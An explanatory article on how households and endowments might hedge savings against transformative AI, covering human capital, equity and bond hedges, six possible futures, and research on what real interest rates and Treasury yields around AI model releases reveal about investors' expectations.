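# Hedging savings and endowments against rapid growth or upheaval from advanced AI

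## The risks being hedged and the financial terms needed

Hedging against advanced AI means arranging savings, debts and supplies so that a household or institution does less badly in the futures where AI would hurt it most. Advanced AI here means transformative AI, which would change living standards at least as much as the industrial revolution did, for instance by automating most human work. It could make economies grow many times faster. It could also push down pay, end in a financial bust, or break the courts, banks and governments that savings depend on for their value.

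Most people's largest asset is pay they have not yet earned. CFA Institute's *Your Client’s Biggest Asset Isn’t in Their Portfolio* (2026), an article for financial advisers, gives the example of a 30-year-old with $50,000 saved and future earnings worth $2 million today. A steady salary normally behaves much like a safe bond, so the saver can take some risk with the $50,000. But AI may cut the value of the salary and at the same time change the price of every share, bond and house the saver could have bought as protection.

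Suppose a household lives on pay from office work, which just covers its spending of $40,000 a year, including mortgage payments, and will do so for twenty years. It has $200,000 in savings and owes $150,000 on a fixed-rate mortgage, so its payments stay the same in dollars whatever happens to pay, prices or interest rates. Economists estimate the present value of future pay by discounting it, which means reducing each payment by a yearly rate to allow for the wait and the risk. At 3 percent a year, the household's future pay is worth about $595,000. *Practical Finance* (Choi, Liu and Liu, 2025), a paper that turns the theory of lifetime investing into spreadsheet formulas, found that risky pay calls for a rate well above the safe one until retirement. At 6 percent, the household's future pay is worth about $459,000, still more than twice its savings.

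Part of the theory dates from 2012, when the economists Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas published a model in which new firms displace old ones and the gains go to innovators whose shares nobody can buy yet. The popular version came in 2017, when the financial writer Josh Brown told readers to own the robots. Of Dollars and Data's blog post *How to Invest for a Post-AGI World* returned to that advice in early 2025. Around the same time, Educating Silicon's *Investing for the Singularity* discussed what would keep its value in a world with superhuman AI. Other writers had already argued, based on low long-term interest rates, that bond investors did not expect transformative AI soon. In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026) applied the 2012 idea to a sudden leap in AI. Chen is an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, and AI agents wrote most of the paper from Chen's outline.

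### Growth, bonds and shares

A growth shock is a sudden, lasting change in how fast an economy's output grows. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares the historical trend for world output, growth of 2.07 percent a year, with several AI scenarios. In one, output grows 18 percent a year after wages collapse. Another draws on former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who suggests that annual growth could reach 30 percent or more by the end of the decade. Output doubles in about 34 years at 2.07 percent, in just over four years at 18 percent, and in under three years at 30 percent.

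The real yield is the yearly return on a bond after inflation. In the United States, investors read it from Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), government bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices. The U.S. Treasury calculates real yields for terms of 5 to 30 years from market quotations and publishes them in *Daily Treasury Rates* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026), the 10-year real yield was 2.91 percent on 2 December 2026, up 1.06 percentage points in a year. At that rate, $100 would grow in ten years to about $133 in today's purchasing power. Ordinary 10-year Treasury bonds yielded 5.07 percent that week, so the two kinds of bond would pay the same if inflation were roughly 2.2 percent a year, the gap between their yields.

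Duration measures how strongly a bond's price falls when yields rise, and it is greater for bonds that mature later. Kotok (2026), in *The Scott Bessent Trade*, reported a real yield of 3.02 percent on 30-year TIPS in August 2026. At that yield, a promise to pay $100, adjusted for inflation, in thirty years costs about $41 now. If the yield rises by one percentage point, the price drops to about $31, a loss of a quarter. The same promise due in five years would lose less than 5 percent. So a bond that is safe to hold until it matures can be quite risky for someone who must sell early.

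The equity premium is the extra average return that investors can expect from shares over safe bonds. Nobody can observe it directly, and CFA Institute's *The Equity Risk Premium* puts most current estimates at 3 to 5 percent a year. Tully (2026), in *Historically, stocks have offered a big premium over bonds*, puts it at just under 1 percentage point, against a long-run average of about 3.5. The calculation starts with the earnings of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, which were $3.80 over the past year for every $100 of share price, or 3.8 percent. It then subtracts a 10-year real yield of 2.86 percent. This method is crude because it counts only last year's profits, so it understates the premium if AI is about to raise profits quickly and overstates it if recent profits were unusually high.

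A broad portfolio holds shares in thousands of companies across countries and industries, in proportion to their market value. A company that makes up 5 percent of the market gets $5 of every $100 invested. If its price doubles and the others don't change, it becomes 9.5 percent of the portfolio without the owner doing anything. Of Dollars and Data points out that this is how people with index funds have come to hold a growing share of their money in the technology giants. Reserves are cash and physical necessities that a household keeps for when income, markets or supplies fail. For the example household, $10,000 of cash covers three months' spending.

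### The difference between a hedge and a bet

A hedge is a holding that pays most in the futures where its owner would otherwise be worst off, even if it lowers the average return. People buy fire insurance, for example, even though the average customer pays in more than they get back, because a dollar matters more to them after a house fire.

Economists call this extra benefit from one more unit of spending marginal utility. In the standard formula it is proportional to

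$$c^{-\gamma}$$

where $c$ is yearly spending and $\gamma$, risk aversion, sets how fast the benefit shrinks as spending rises. Choi and colleagues use values from 4 to 10 and treat 10 as the upper limit of what is reasonable. Take $\gamma = 4$. If the household's spending falls from $40,000 to $30,000, an extra dollar becomes about 3.2 times as valuable to it as before. If spending doubles to $80,000, the extra dollar is worth a sixteenth as much. With $\gamma = 10$ the first figure is nearly 18.

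Suppose that AI is equally likely to take off or stall, and that a holding of AI shares adds $5,000 to its owner's spending in a take-off and subtracts $5,000 in a stall. On average, the shares earn nothing. A translator whose work AI may automate would have $30,000 to spend after a take-off and $40,000 after a stall. With the shares, the translator would have $35,000 either way. An engineer at an AI company who is paid partly in its stock already does better in a take-off, with $50,000 to spend compared with $40,000 after a stall. The shares would widen that gap, leaving the engineer with $55,000 after a take-off and $35,000 after a stall.

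At $\gamma = 4$, the translator's original prospects are worth the same as a certain $33,600, and buying the shares leaves the translator $1,400 better off. The engineer's prospects fall from the equivalent of $43,900 to $40,900. Both buyers faced the same price and odds, but the engineer's job already carried this exposure, and the shares widened the gap between the engineer's two outcomes from $10,000 to $20,000.

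A bet is a holding that someone buys because they think its price is too low for the odds. They profit only if they are right where other investors are wrong. The translator's shares would still help as a hedge even if they lost $1,000 a year on average. The most common objection to AI shares, which Of Dollars and Data also raises, is that investors have already bid up their prices in anticipation of powerful AI. If so, there is little reason to buy the shares as a bet, but they could still work as a more expensive hedge.

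But the translator's hedge works only if AI shares rise in the same future in which translation pay falls. Competition between cheap models could wipe out both the translator's income and the AI companies' profits, or the gains could go to companies in which the public holds no shares. Chen's model includes this second problem. The household can buy listed AI shares but not founders' stakes or shares in firms that do not exist yet, so it can only partly protect itself.

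Choi and colleagues put the link between pay and shares into a formula for the fraction of savings to hold in shares (anything from none to all):

$$\alpha^*\left(1+\frac{H}{W}\right)-\beta\,\frac{H}{W}$$

$W$ is savings and $H$ is the value of future pay. $\alpha^*$ is the fraction that someone with no future pay would hold in shares, and $\beta$ measures how pay moves with the stock market. A $\beta$ of 0.1 means that a 10 percent fall in the market goes with a lasting 1 percent fall in pay. With risk aversion of 7 and an equity premium of 2 percentage points, $\alpha^*$ is 15.5 percent. The example household has $H/W$ of about 2.3, so the formula gives 51 percent in shares if pay and the market are unrelated. If $\beta$ is 0.1, as it might be for the engineer, the fraction in shares falls to 28 percent. If $\beta$ is −0.1 because whatever lifts the market also destroys office work, the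 fraction rises to 74 percent.

The value of $\beta$ therefore deserves a lot of debate, and history is little help in estimating it. The paper cites an estimate that the correlation between pay and share returns for American households from 1980 to 2020 was 0.007, or practically zero. But machines did not take over office work in general during those forty years. The formula also assumes ordinary ups and downs in pay, which do not include the sudden end of an occupation.

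### Six futures

The outcomes worth preparing for fall into roughly six groups. They can follow one another, and they are not necessarily equally likely.

In *ordinary growth*, AI spreads the way earlier office technology did, and output keeps growing at roughly its old rate. A Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could raise yearly world output by 7 percent over ten years fits this scenario, because it amounts to about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year.

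In an *AI bust*, revenue from AI falls far short of what investors expected when they bought, share prices drop sharply, and lenders to the industry lose money. The technology may keep improving throughout.

In a *boom with wages holding*, a growth shock occurs and AI makes the household's kind of work more valuable, or at least cannot replace it. Pay rises along with output.

In a *boom with wages falling*, the growth shock occurs and AI does the household's work for less money. Output and profits rise sharply while pay falls.

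In a *political rupture*, a government seizes or freezes property, or war or a coup stops the courts, banks and exchanges from working. Owners can no longer count on getting what they own, whether output is rising or collapsing.

In a *human catastrophe*, AI or people using it kill most or all of humanity, or leave the survivors with no say over their future. In the worst cases, no markets or savers remain.

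| Future | Wages | Share prices | Safe bonds | Usefulness of money | How much savings matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | Rise slowly | Rise unevenly | Pay as promised | Normal | As much as they always have |
| AI bust | Stagnate; some people lose their jobs | Fall sharply, AI shares most | Usually hold or gain, unless inflation rises | Normal, and cash is scarce | A great deal for anyone out of work |
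| Boom, wages holding | Rise with output or faster | Rise overall; some old firms fail | Long bonds probably lose value as yields rise | Normal, but an extra dollar adds little | Little |
| Boom, wages falling | Fall for work that AI can do | Rise strongly for owners of AI, unevenly for others | As in the other boom | High for those who have lost pay | Most of all |
| Political rupture | Unpredictable; employers may stop paying | Exchanges may close, or owners may lose title | Government may default or freeze payment | Doubtful | The kind matters more than the amount |
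| Human catastrophe | None in the worst cases | Worthless | Worthless | None | Hardly at all |

The two booms can happen at once to different households, depending on the jobs they hold when AI gets good enough to compete. In the model of *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), when AI advances, the workers it can replace compete with it on price, and their wages fall outright. With the same advance, wages in some jobs that produce final goods keep pace with output, and wages for work that complements AI grow faster than output.

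In Chen's illustration of a wage-cutting boom, total output is assumed to rise by 50 percent while the household's share of it halves, so its spending falls by a quarter, from $40,000 to $30,000 for the example household. Dividends are also assumed to more than triple at AI companies and to rise by a fifth at all other listed companies. Savings matter most in this scenario because shares pay more when each dollar is worth about three times as much to the household.

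Savings can matter even if AI succeeds, because output could boom while wages fall. The common argument that savings matter only if AI disappoints, because otherwise everyone will be rich or dead, leaves out this case. Educating Silicon sets aside human extinction and an AI that shares its surplus with everybody, since investment results are irrelevant in either, and considers the middle ground where property rights and markets survive. How wide that middle ground is depends heavily on politics. In Chen's more extreme case, output grows tenfold, but the household's spending halves because its share of output falls to a twentieth of what it was. A 30 percent tax on the AI owners would then raise the household's spending to three and a half times its level before the boom, even if the government wasted more than a quarter of the money. A household that could count on such a tax would need a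 hedge much less.

In a catastrophe, the formula for marginal utility breaks down. Taken literally, it makes a dollar infinitely valuable to someone with nothing to spend, which implies that people should put everything they have into a claim that pays out upon extinction, even though nobody would be alive to collect. Chen notes in the preface that consumption after extinction is better left undefined than set to zero, and in the model every asset pays nothing in that event. Political rupture is harder to classify because some savings may survive it and others may not. For example, $10,000 of food, fuel and cash in the house could be worth more than $200,000 in an account the owner cannot reach.

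## What interest rates should do if investors expect transformative AI

A household that wants protection against transformative AI has to buy it at market prices, which depend on what other investors already expect. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that real interest rates are the best indicator of those expectations. People have little reason to save if they expect to be rich or dead soon. When fewer people lend, borrowers must offer higher rates. Real yields on long bonds should therefore rise years before transformative AI arrives, whether investors think it will enrich humanity or wipe it out.

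### The rule linking growth, extinction and interest

A household spends $40,000 this year and expects to spend 10 percent more, $44,000, next year. If γ is 1, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to one divided by spending, so a dollar next year is worth 91 percent as much to the household as a dollar now. It will lend a dollar only if it gets back at least $1.10. If it is also slightly impatient and values next year's wellbeing 1 percent less than this year's, it wants $1.11. If there is also a 2 percent chance that nobody will be alive to collect, it wants $1.13.

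In general, a lender is indifferent between spending a dollar and lending it when

$$1 = e^{-\rho}\,(1-\delta)\,(1+r)\,(1+g)^{-\gamma}$$

where $\rho$ is impatience, $\delta$ is the yearly risk of extinction, $r$ is the real interest rate and $g$ is the growth of spending. Taking logarithms of both sides gives, for small numbers,

$$r \approx \rho + \delta + \gamma g$$

Economists call this the Ramsey rule, although they usually fold the risk of death into $\rho$. With $\rho$ at 1 percent, $\gamma$ at 1 and no risk of extinction, annual growth of 2 percent gives a real rate of 3 percent, and growth of 10 percent gives 11 percent. An extinction risk of 2 percent a year adds 2 points to either figure. Growth of 30 percent, the threshold Chow and colleagues use for transformative AI that goes well, gives a real rate of 31 percent, while real rates in their data never went above 5 percent.

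The γ in this rule measures both dislike of risk, as in the translator's choice of AI shares, and dislike of uneven spending over time. A value of 4 is reasonable for the translator, but here it would imply a real interest rate of 9 percent when growth is 2 percent, far above what safe bonds pay. Some economists use more elaborate preferences that separate the two dislikes, so that only the dislike of uneven spending multiplies growth.

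Share prices are harder to interpret than bond yields because hopes of growth and fears of extinction can move them in opposite directions. Even on its own, faster growth has an unclear effect. If a share's dividends grow with the economy forever, its price is roughly this year's dividend divided by $r-g$. Without extinction risk, $r-g$ equals $\rho+(\gamma-1)g$. At γ = 1, growth doesn't affect the price. At γ = 2, a jump in growth from 2 to 10 percent raises the divisor from 3 to 11 percent and cuts the price by almost three quarters, because the higher interest rate outweighs the faster dividend growth.

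### Growth and real rates across countries

Chow and colleagues began with inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher real yields tended to be followed by a decade of faster growth. At the end of 2022, the American 10-year real yield was 1.6 percent, for which a linear fit to the data predicts growth of 2.6 percent a year. For the British yield of −0.2 percent, it predicts 0.7 percent. Because the decades overlap and the four economies move together, there are far fewer independent observations than data points.

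*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) uses professional forecasts of growth and inflation ten years ahead for 89 countries. When forecasters raised expected growth by one percentage point, real rates rose by 0.53 points on average, with estimates ranging from 0.2 to 1 point depending on the measure. If that average is a fair estimate of γ, the coefficient on growth in the Ramsey rule, a jump in growth from 2 to 10 percent would raise real rates by about 4 points, half of what γ = 1 implies.

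But changes in expected growth account for at most a tenth of the changes in real rates. The main estimates also exclude cases where expected growth moved by more than half a percentage point between surveys, although including them doesn't change the sign of the relationship. Applying these estimates to an AI boom means extrapolating from small revisions to a shock of 8 or even 28 percentage points.

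Earlier studies found a weak or even negative link between growth and real rates. Andrews and Farboodi (2026) note in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that those studies used shorter-term rates, other measures of inflation, or both. The 2023 draft contained only a placeholder for a planned causal test using news about patents. A later version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025), concludes that higher growth expectations cause higher long-term real rates.

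There is no comparable record for extinction, so Chow and colleagues look at people whose own chances of survival changed. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the mechanism, but a dying person may still save for children, whereas extinction leaves no heirs. The forum post reports that people who feared nuclear war during the Cold War saved less, but the 2023 paper reports that they saved more.

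### What the low rates of 2023 implied

To turn AI forecasts into interest rates, Chow and colleagues used researcher Ajeya Cotra's published probabilities for when transformative AI would arrive. They smoothed these into a yearly chance of arrival of 2 percent until 2030, 3 percent until 2036 and 4 percent until 2052. They assumed that transformative AI would have a 15 percent chance of killing everyone and an 85 percent chance of raising growth to 30 percent a year. Without it, growth would stay at 1.8 percent.

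The model gives a real rate of 2.8 percent without AI and a 30-year rate of 5.9 percent with Cotra's probabilities. The actual 30-year yield was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022 and had been below zero as recently as that March. Simple models of this kind usually give rates that are too high, so the paper puts more weight on the 3 points that AI adds than on the level. With shorter timelines, AI adds 6.5 points for a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by 2032 and 13 points for a 50 percent chance by 2027.

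The paper concluded that investors gave very low odds to transformative AI within ten years, and not especially high odds even within thirty to fifty. If investors were wrong, U.S. Treasury bonds alone were mispriced by about $1 trillion. The paper leaned towards trusting the market.

### How little a long yield reveals about a minority chance

The 13-point figure depends on the model keeping the same yearly probability after 2027, so a 50 percent chance in the first five years becomes a chance of more than 98 percent over thirty. Many people who worry about AI instead believe that it may transform the world soon, but that if it doesn't, the current approach has probably reached its limits. Their beliefs would move a 30-year yield far less.

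The largest possible effect is simple to work out. Let $P$ be the price today of a bond that pays one dollar, adjusted for inflation, in $T$ years. Its yield is

$$y = -\frac{\ln P}{T}$$

Now suppose that in a fraction $p$ of futures the dollar is worthless to whoever holds the bond. Andrews and Farboodi point out that this could happen at either extreme, because the dead cannot spend it and people with everything they want do not need it. If the other futures are unchanged, the price falls to $(1-p)P$, and the yield rises by

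$$-\frac{\ln(1-p)}{T}$$

A payout cannot be worth less than zero, so this is a ceiling. For $p$ = 20 percent and $T$ = 30, the ceiling is 0.74 percentage points, and for $p$ = 50 percent it is 2.3 points. The table gives the ceiling, in percentage points, for bonds of different lengths when the transformation comes before the bond matures.

| Chance that the payout becomes worthless | 5-year bond | 10-year bond | 30-year bond |
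|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.35 |
| 20% | 4.5 | 2.2 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 13.9 | 6.9 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 46.1 | 23.0 | 7.7 |

The bound also explains most of the 2023 model's rise in interest rates. Cotra's yearly chances add up to about 63 percent by 2052, which puts the bound at 3.3 percentage points, or 3.5 with yearly compounding. The model produced a rise of 3.1 points. This is close to the bound because ten years of 30 percent growth make people almost fourteen times richer, so an extra dollar is nearly worthless to them. For the same reason, raising the chance that AI kills everyone once it arrives from zero to 100 percent increases the 30-year rate only from 5.8 to 6.3 percent.

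A low long-term yield is therefore good evidence that investors don't widely believe transformation is nearly certain, but it can't reliably show whether they see a one-in-five chance. A rise of 0.74 points is smaller than the 1.06-point rise in the 10-year real yield in the year to December 2026. Shorter-term bonds should react more to a chance of transformation in the near future, but central bank policy also affects them more.

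### Better goods, uncertainty and investors who do nothing

The Ramsey rule assumes that richer people benefit less from an extra dollar. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, a January 2025 blog post, quotes a challenge to this assumption from Nicholas Decker. Growth brings better goods as well as more of them, as it did with televisions, which became both cheaper and much better. If goods improve enough while their prices stay the same, an extra dollar will benefit people more in the future than it does today, and they should save more. For example, if AI produced a $50,000 treatment that added ten healthy years to a life, a household whose spending had doubled to $80,000 might value an extra dollar more than it does now.

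Chow and colleagues accept in the 2023 paper that enough new goods could break the link between growth and interest rates. A strong concern for status could also break it, since growth that raises everyone's income equally leaves nobody ahead of the neighbors. Neither possibility weakens the effect of expected extinction on interest rates. A reply to the forum post *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* argues that new goods have historically slowed the fall in marginal utility without reversing it. That seems right for most of what people buy, though much longer lives could be an exception, as noted in the same discussion. In the formula, new goods act like a lower γ, and the estimate of 0.53 presumably already reflects the new goods that came with past growth.

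Uncertainty can do more damage to the argument. When growth is uncertain and follows a bell curve, the rule gains another term:

$$r = \rho + \gamma g - \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma^2 v$$

where $v$ is the variance of growth. The term stands for precautionary saving, the money people put aside because things might go badly. Suppose the $40,000 household thinks that next year it is equally likely to have $80,000 to spend or $30,000. Its average spending will rise by more than a third. Yet with γ = 4 an extra dollar next year is worth 1.6 times as much to it as a dollar today, because the bad outcome dominates the calculation. Impatience aside, it would lend even if it expected to lose 38 percent of the money. With γ = 1 it would want a return of 9 percent. The same beliefs about AI can therefore push rates either way, depending on how much people fear the bad outcome.

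Officials at the U.S. Federal Reserve also disagree about the direction, according to *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026). Barr, a Fed governor, expects AI to raise the long-run real rate, because companies will borrow to invest in it and households that expect better pay will save less. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, and Miran, a governor in 2025, stress that AI lowers the cost of production, which lets the central bank keep real rates low for some time without overheating the economy. Both views could be right over a few years, because the Ramsey rule describes the long run, after prices and wages have adjusted, and a central bank has much more control over rates before then.

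Expected extinction affects interest rates only if people act on it, and they gain little by doing so. Suppose extinction risk is 2 percent a year, γ = 1, and the household can shift its $40,000 a year freely across the next twenty years at zero interest. Its best plan is to spend about $48,000 in the first year and gradually cut back to about $33,000 in the last. Compared with spending $40,000 every year, this plan is worth as much to the household as an extra $270 a year, and the gain disappears if the real interest rate on borrowing is 2 percent.

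Large investors could still move the market if they saw a profit in it. But a bet that yields will rise pays off only if other investors change their minds while there is still time to spend the winnings. One commenter on the 2023 post doubted that traders had assigned any probability to transformative AI. Another wrote that nobody at Jane Street, a trading firm, would put the firm's money into a multi-year bet on interest rates. Others replied that with so much money at stake, somebody would surely have looked into the question.

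The commenters also argued over how the market reacted to the start of the Covid pandemic. Forum users were discussing the virus in late January 2020, but American shares didn't begin to crash until around 20 February. One commenter defended the market by arguing that 21 February was the first day that three countries outside China each had ten or more new confirmed cases. If investors tend to wait for that kind of confirmation, bond yields may give little warning of something that has never happened before.

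### Two models in which ownership decides the rate

The rule treats the economy as one household. Chow and colleagues argue that even if AI made only a small elite very rich, the elite's reluctance to save would still set the interest rate, because prices roughly reflect investors' views in proportion to their wealth. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has built two models in which ownership matters, and they give opposite results.

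In the model of Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, AI takes over all human work on the day it arrives, and the pay for that work goes to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share depends on the capital it owns on that day:

$$\text{share of AI labor} = \frac{(k_i/K)^{\lambda}}{\int (k_j/K)^{\lambda}\,dj}$$

Here $k_i$ is the household's capital and $K$ is the average. If λ is 0, every household gets an equal share of AI labor regardless of wealth. If λ is 1, a household with 10 percent more capital gets 10 percent more AI labor.

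Capital then works partly like a lottery ticket. If AI has a 4 percent chance of arriving next year, and each $100 of capital would bring its owner AI labor worth $150, that chance adds an average of $6 to the ordinary profit on the $100. A bond offers no such chance, so nobody will lend unless the bond pays about 6 percentage points more than the ordinary profit on capital. This calculation ignores differences in marginal utility, which the full model includes.

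| Beliefs about when AI arrives | λ | One-year rate | 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 0 | 3.05% | 7.21% |
| Cotra | 1 | 9.85% | 12.22% |
| Metaculus, a forecasting site | 0 | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| Metaculus, a forecasting site | 1 | 16.34% | 12.47% |

Metaculus forecasters expected AI sooner, so households compete harder to save in the first year. Higher values of λ add little to the one-year rate, which is 18.51 percent at λ = 4 under the Metaculus forecast. No household gets ahead of the others, because they are identical and all save the same amount. They save about 80 percent of output, which Maresca admits is extreme.

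The high rates also depend on the assumption that bonds don't count toward a person's share of AI labor. If AI labor went to people in proportion to all their wealth, including bonds, lending would offer the same prospect of receiving it as owning capital, and the gap between the two returns would close. Heavy saving would then push both returns down. It is not obvious why a government or market that allocated control of AI according to wealth would ignore Treasury bonds.

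Maresca's 2026 model drops the assumption that everyone can invest in the same assets. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* reproduces the abstract. In the main version of the model, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year, the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero, and the equity premium widens from 6 percent to more than 20. Bond yields fall slightly at every maturity, even when AI spreads very fast. Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*, a July 2026 newsletter, quotes the explanation that people who live on their pay and cannot invest in risky capital save "in a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power". They can buy only safe assets, and their demand drives the safe rate down.

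Expectations of transformative AI could lower real interest rates instead of raising them, depending on who buys the bonds and what else those buyers can own. In the Ramsey rule, $g$ is the spending growth of the people whose saving sets the bond's price, which may differ from the growth of the economy. Suppose they are office workers who expect their spending to fall from $40,000 to $30,000 over ten years. Their $g$ is −2.8 percent a year, so with $\rho$ at 1 percent and $\gamma$ at 1 they would accept a real rate of about −1.8 percent. With the same $\rho$ and $\gamma$, owners of capital whose spending grew by 11 percent a year would require 12 percent.

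The owners could profit by borrowing from the workers at a rate near zero and buying more shares, but enough of this borrowing would raise the safe rate again. The rate would therefore stay near zero only if something held the owners back, such as the shares' risk or borrowing limits. Wealthy households might also add to the demand for safe assets. Andrews and Farboodi mention a related argument by Caballero, in which AI's gains go to rich households that save much of their income, partly in safe assets.

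According to Blockworks, Maresca regards the two models as the ends of the range of theoretical possibilities. That range matters for a household's choice of bonds because yields could drop in a boom with falling wages, and long bonds would gain value just as the household's pay shrank. The 2026 model's assumption about access fits people with retirement accounts, who can buy an index fund, much better than the many workers who have hardly any savings to invest.

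### Halperin's position in 2026

Halperin, by then an economist at the University of Virginia, still defended the argument in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded on 31 March. The 30-year real yield was 2.75 percent that day, the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within historical norms. Halperin concluded that markets were not confidently forecasting growth of 10 or 30 percent any time soon. Growth of 5 percent would be astounding by modern standards, but Halperin thought an expectation of it would be hard to detect in interest rates. At γ = 1, a rise in expected growth from 2 to 5 percent would add 3 points to real rates. At the measured value of 0.53, it would add only 1.6 points, less than half of the roughly 3.5 points that long-term rates had risen since the depths of the pandemic.

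Halperin attributed that rise mostly to monetary policy and the fight against inflation, but thought that borrowing for AI data centers was probably adding to it. Meta, for example, had just sold about $27 billion of bonds. Such borrowing raises rates by increasing the demand for savings, and this can happen when only a few companies expect large profits, even if no household expects to be rich. Halperin found a boom like that of the late 1990s quite plausible, and thought that a much greater acceleration was possible in the longer run if AI came close to automating all human work.

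The yield of 2.75 percent could mean that investors see no chance of transformative AI, or that they see roughly a 20 percent chance of it by 2043. The 2023 model gives a yield of 2.8 percent for a world with no chance of transformative AI. But the yield is also 1.15 percentage points higher than at the end of 2022, and in the same model a 20 percent chance by 2043 adds 1.1 points. Chow and colleagues had warned that their model was unreliable on the level of rates and better on changes, which favors the second interpretation, but only if nothing else pushed yields up over that period.

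## What bond markets have shown from 2022 to late 2026

Many things besides AI affect long-term yields, so Andrews and Farboodi looked at how yields changed in the weeks around major AI model releases, when investors learned something about how fast AI was improving. Yields fell, although Chow and colleagues' argument implies they should rise. Then in 2026 yields climbed to their highest in more than twenty years.

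### Yields around 30 model releases

The July 2026 version of the study covers 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major version of its main model, from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to December 2025. Andrews and Farboodi chose these four companies because their models most often led a public ranking in which users compare chatbots' answers. They tracked the yields of ordinary Treasuries and TIPS from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after it, about six weeks each way.

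On average, yields at some maturities fell by more than 0.1 percentage points and were still lower 30 trading days after a model's release. The fall usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Some outsiders see models early. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had GPT-4.5 a week before the public did, but a one-week head start would not fully explain a fall that began two or three weeks ahead.

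Sixteen of the releases came in 2025, so the periods around them overlap. Andrews and Farboodi therefore used a regression that divides each day's change in yields among all nearby releases, assuming their effects add up.

A fall of 0.1 points could still be luck, since yields move for many reasons. In the permutation test, the researchers drew 5,000 sets of random dates, matching the number of real releases in each year, and checked how often these gave a change as large as the real dates did. This assumes that companies could just as easily have released their models on any other trading day that year, which would be wrong if one company's release led rivals to release theirs sooner. The time-shift test avoids that assumption by keeping the real release dates and sliding the whole record of yields backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days. It leaves out releases after 7 July 2025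 because there was not yet enough data after them.

Andrews and Farboodi also sorted the releases by whether Metaculus's median forecast date for the first general AI system moved earlier or later. It moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of 13. The table gives the probability of seeing a change in yields at least as large as the real one if releases made no difference. These probabilities account for the number of bonds tested, since one bond in a dozen can easily look unusual by chance.

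| Releases | Trading days each side | Permutation test | Time-shift test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 15 | 3.9% | 8.0% |
| All 30 | 30 | 13.2% | 15.0% |
| 17 with earlier forecasts | 15 | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| 17 with earlier forecasts | 30 | 4.0% | 12.0% |
| 13 with later forecasts | 15 | 97.6% | 100% |
| 13 with later forecasts | 30 | 74.4% | 100% |

For all the releases together, only one of the four results is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The evidence is much stronger for the 17 releases that brought forecasts forward. In the shorter window, yields fell more when the forecast moved forward by a larger amount, with a rank correlation of 0.61 for 10-year TIPS. This relationship was no longer statistically significant in the longer window.

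Leaving out any one release made little difference, so the result does not depend on GPT-4 alone, which came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023. Leaving out certain pairs or trios made the result statistically insignificant. The falls at long maturities remained after controls for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news. Oddly, neither the S&P 500 nor shares in Nvidia, whose chips several of these companies use, moved consistently around the same dates. The result is worth taking seriously, but it comes from three years of data in which much else happened.

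### What the falls could mean

Andrews and Farboodi first interpret the falls with a simple model that treats the economy as one household. From TIPS yields, they calculate the interest rate investors accept today for loans that start in ten years. Around the average release, this rate fell by 0.098 percentage points compared with other dates. Under the Ramsey rule with γ = 2, this could mean that expected yearly consumption growth fell by 0.049 points, that the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) fell by 0.098 points, or some mix of the two.

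Rates for the most distant years fell by about the same amount as other rates. Precautionary saving could also lower rates, but it should have lowered the most distant ones more, because uncertainty about growth builds up over time.

The researchers also compared ordinary Treasuries with TIPS that mature on the same day. Both would be worthless to their owners after an extreme outcome, so a change in its probability should move both prices by the same percentage. At long maturities, ordinary Treasuries gained more than TIPS, so something else must have changed as well. Investors probably came to expect less inflation in the long run.

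Andrews and Farboodi do not insist on the simple model, partly because the changes it implies are so large. Over 30 releases, expected growth would have fallen by a total of 1.47 percentage points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 2.93 points. Investors who expected 2 percent growth in November 2022 would have expected about 0.5 percent by the end of 2025. If a lower chance of an extreme outcome were the whole explanation, that chance must have started at 2.93 percent a year or more, yet the 30-year real yield was only 1.6 percent at the end of 2022.

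In other models, yields can fall while investors become more optimistic about growth. Yields fall in Maresca's 2026 model because the workers who buy safe bonds expect to lose out, and in Caballero's because the rich save more of their gains. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, propose that growth from AI makes the US government more likely to pay its debts in full.

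The Congressional Budget Office estimates that if productivity grew 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly for a decade, federal revenue would fall by $572 billion, but mandatory spending, such as public pensions, would fall by only $43 billion. Spending would change little because pensions that people already receive rise with prices rather than wages, and spending on health care for the old depends mainly on how many old people there are. Faster growth would likewise raise revenue much more than spending, so most of the extra revenue would be available to pay bondholders.

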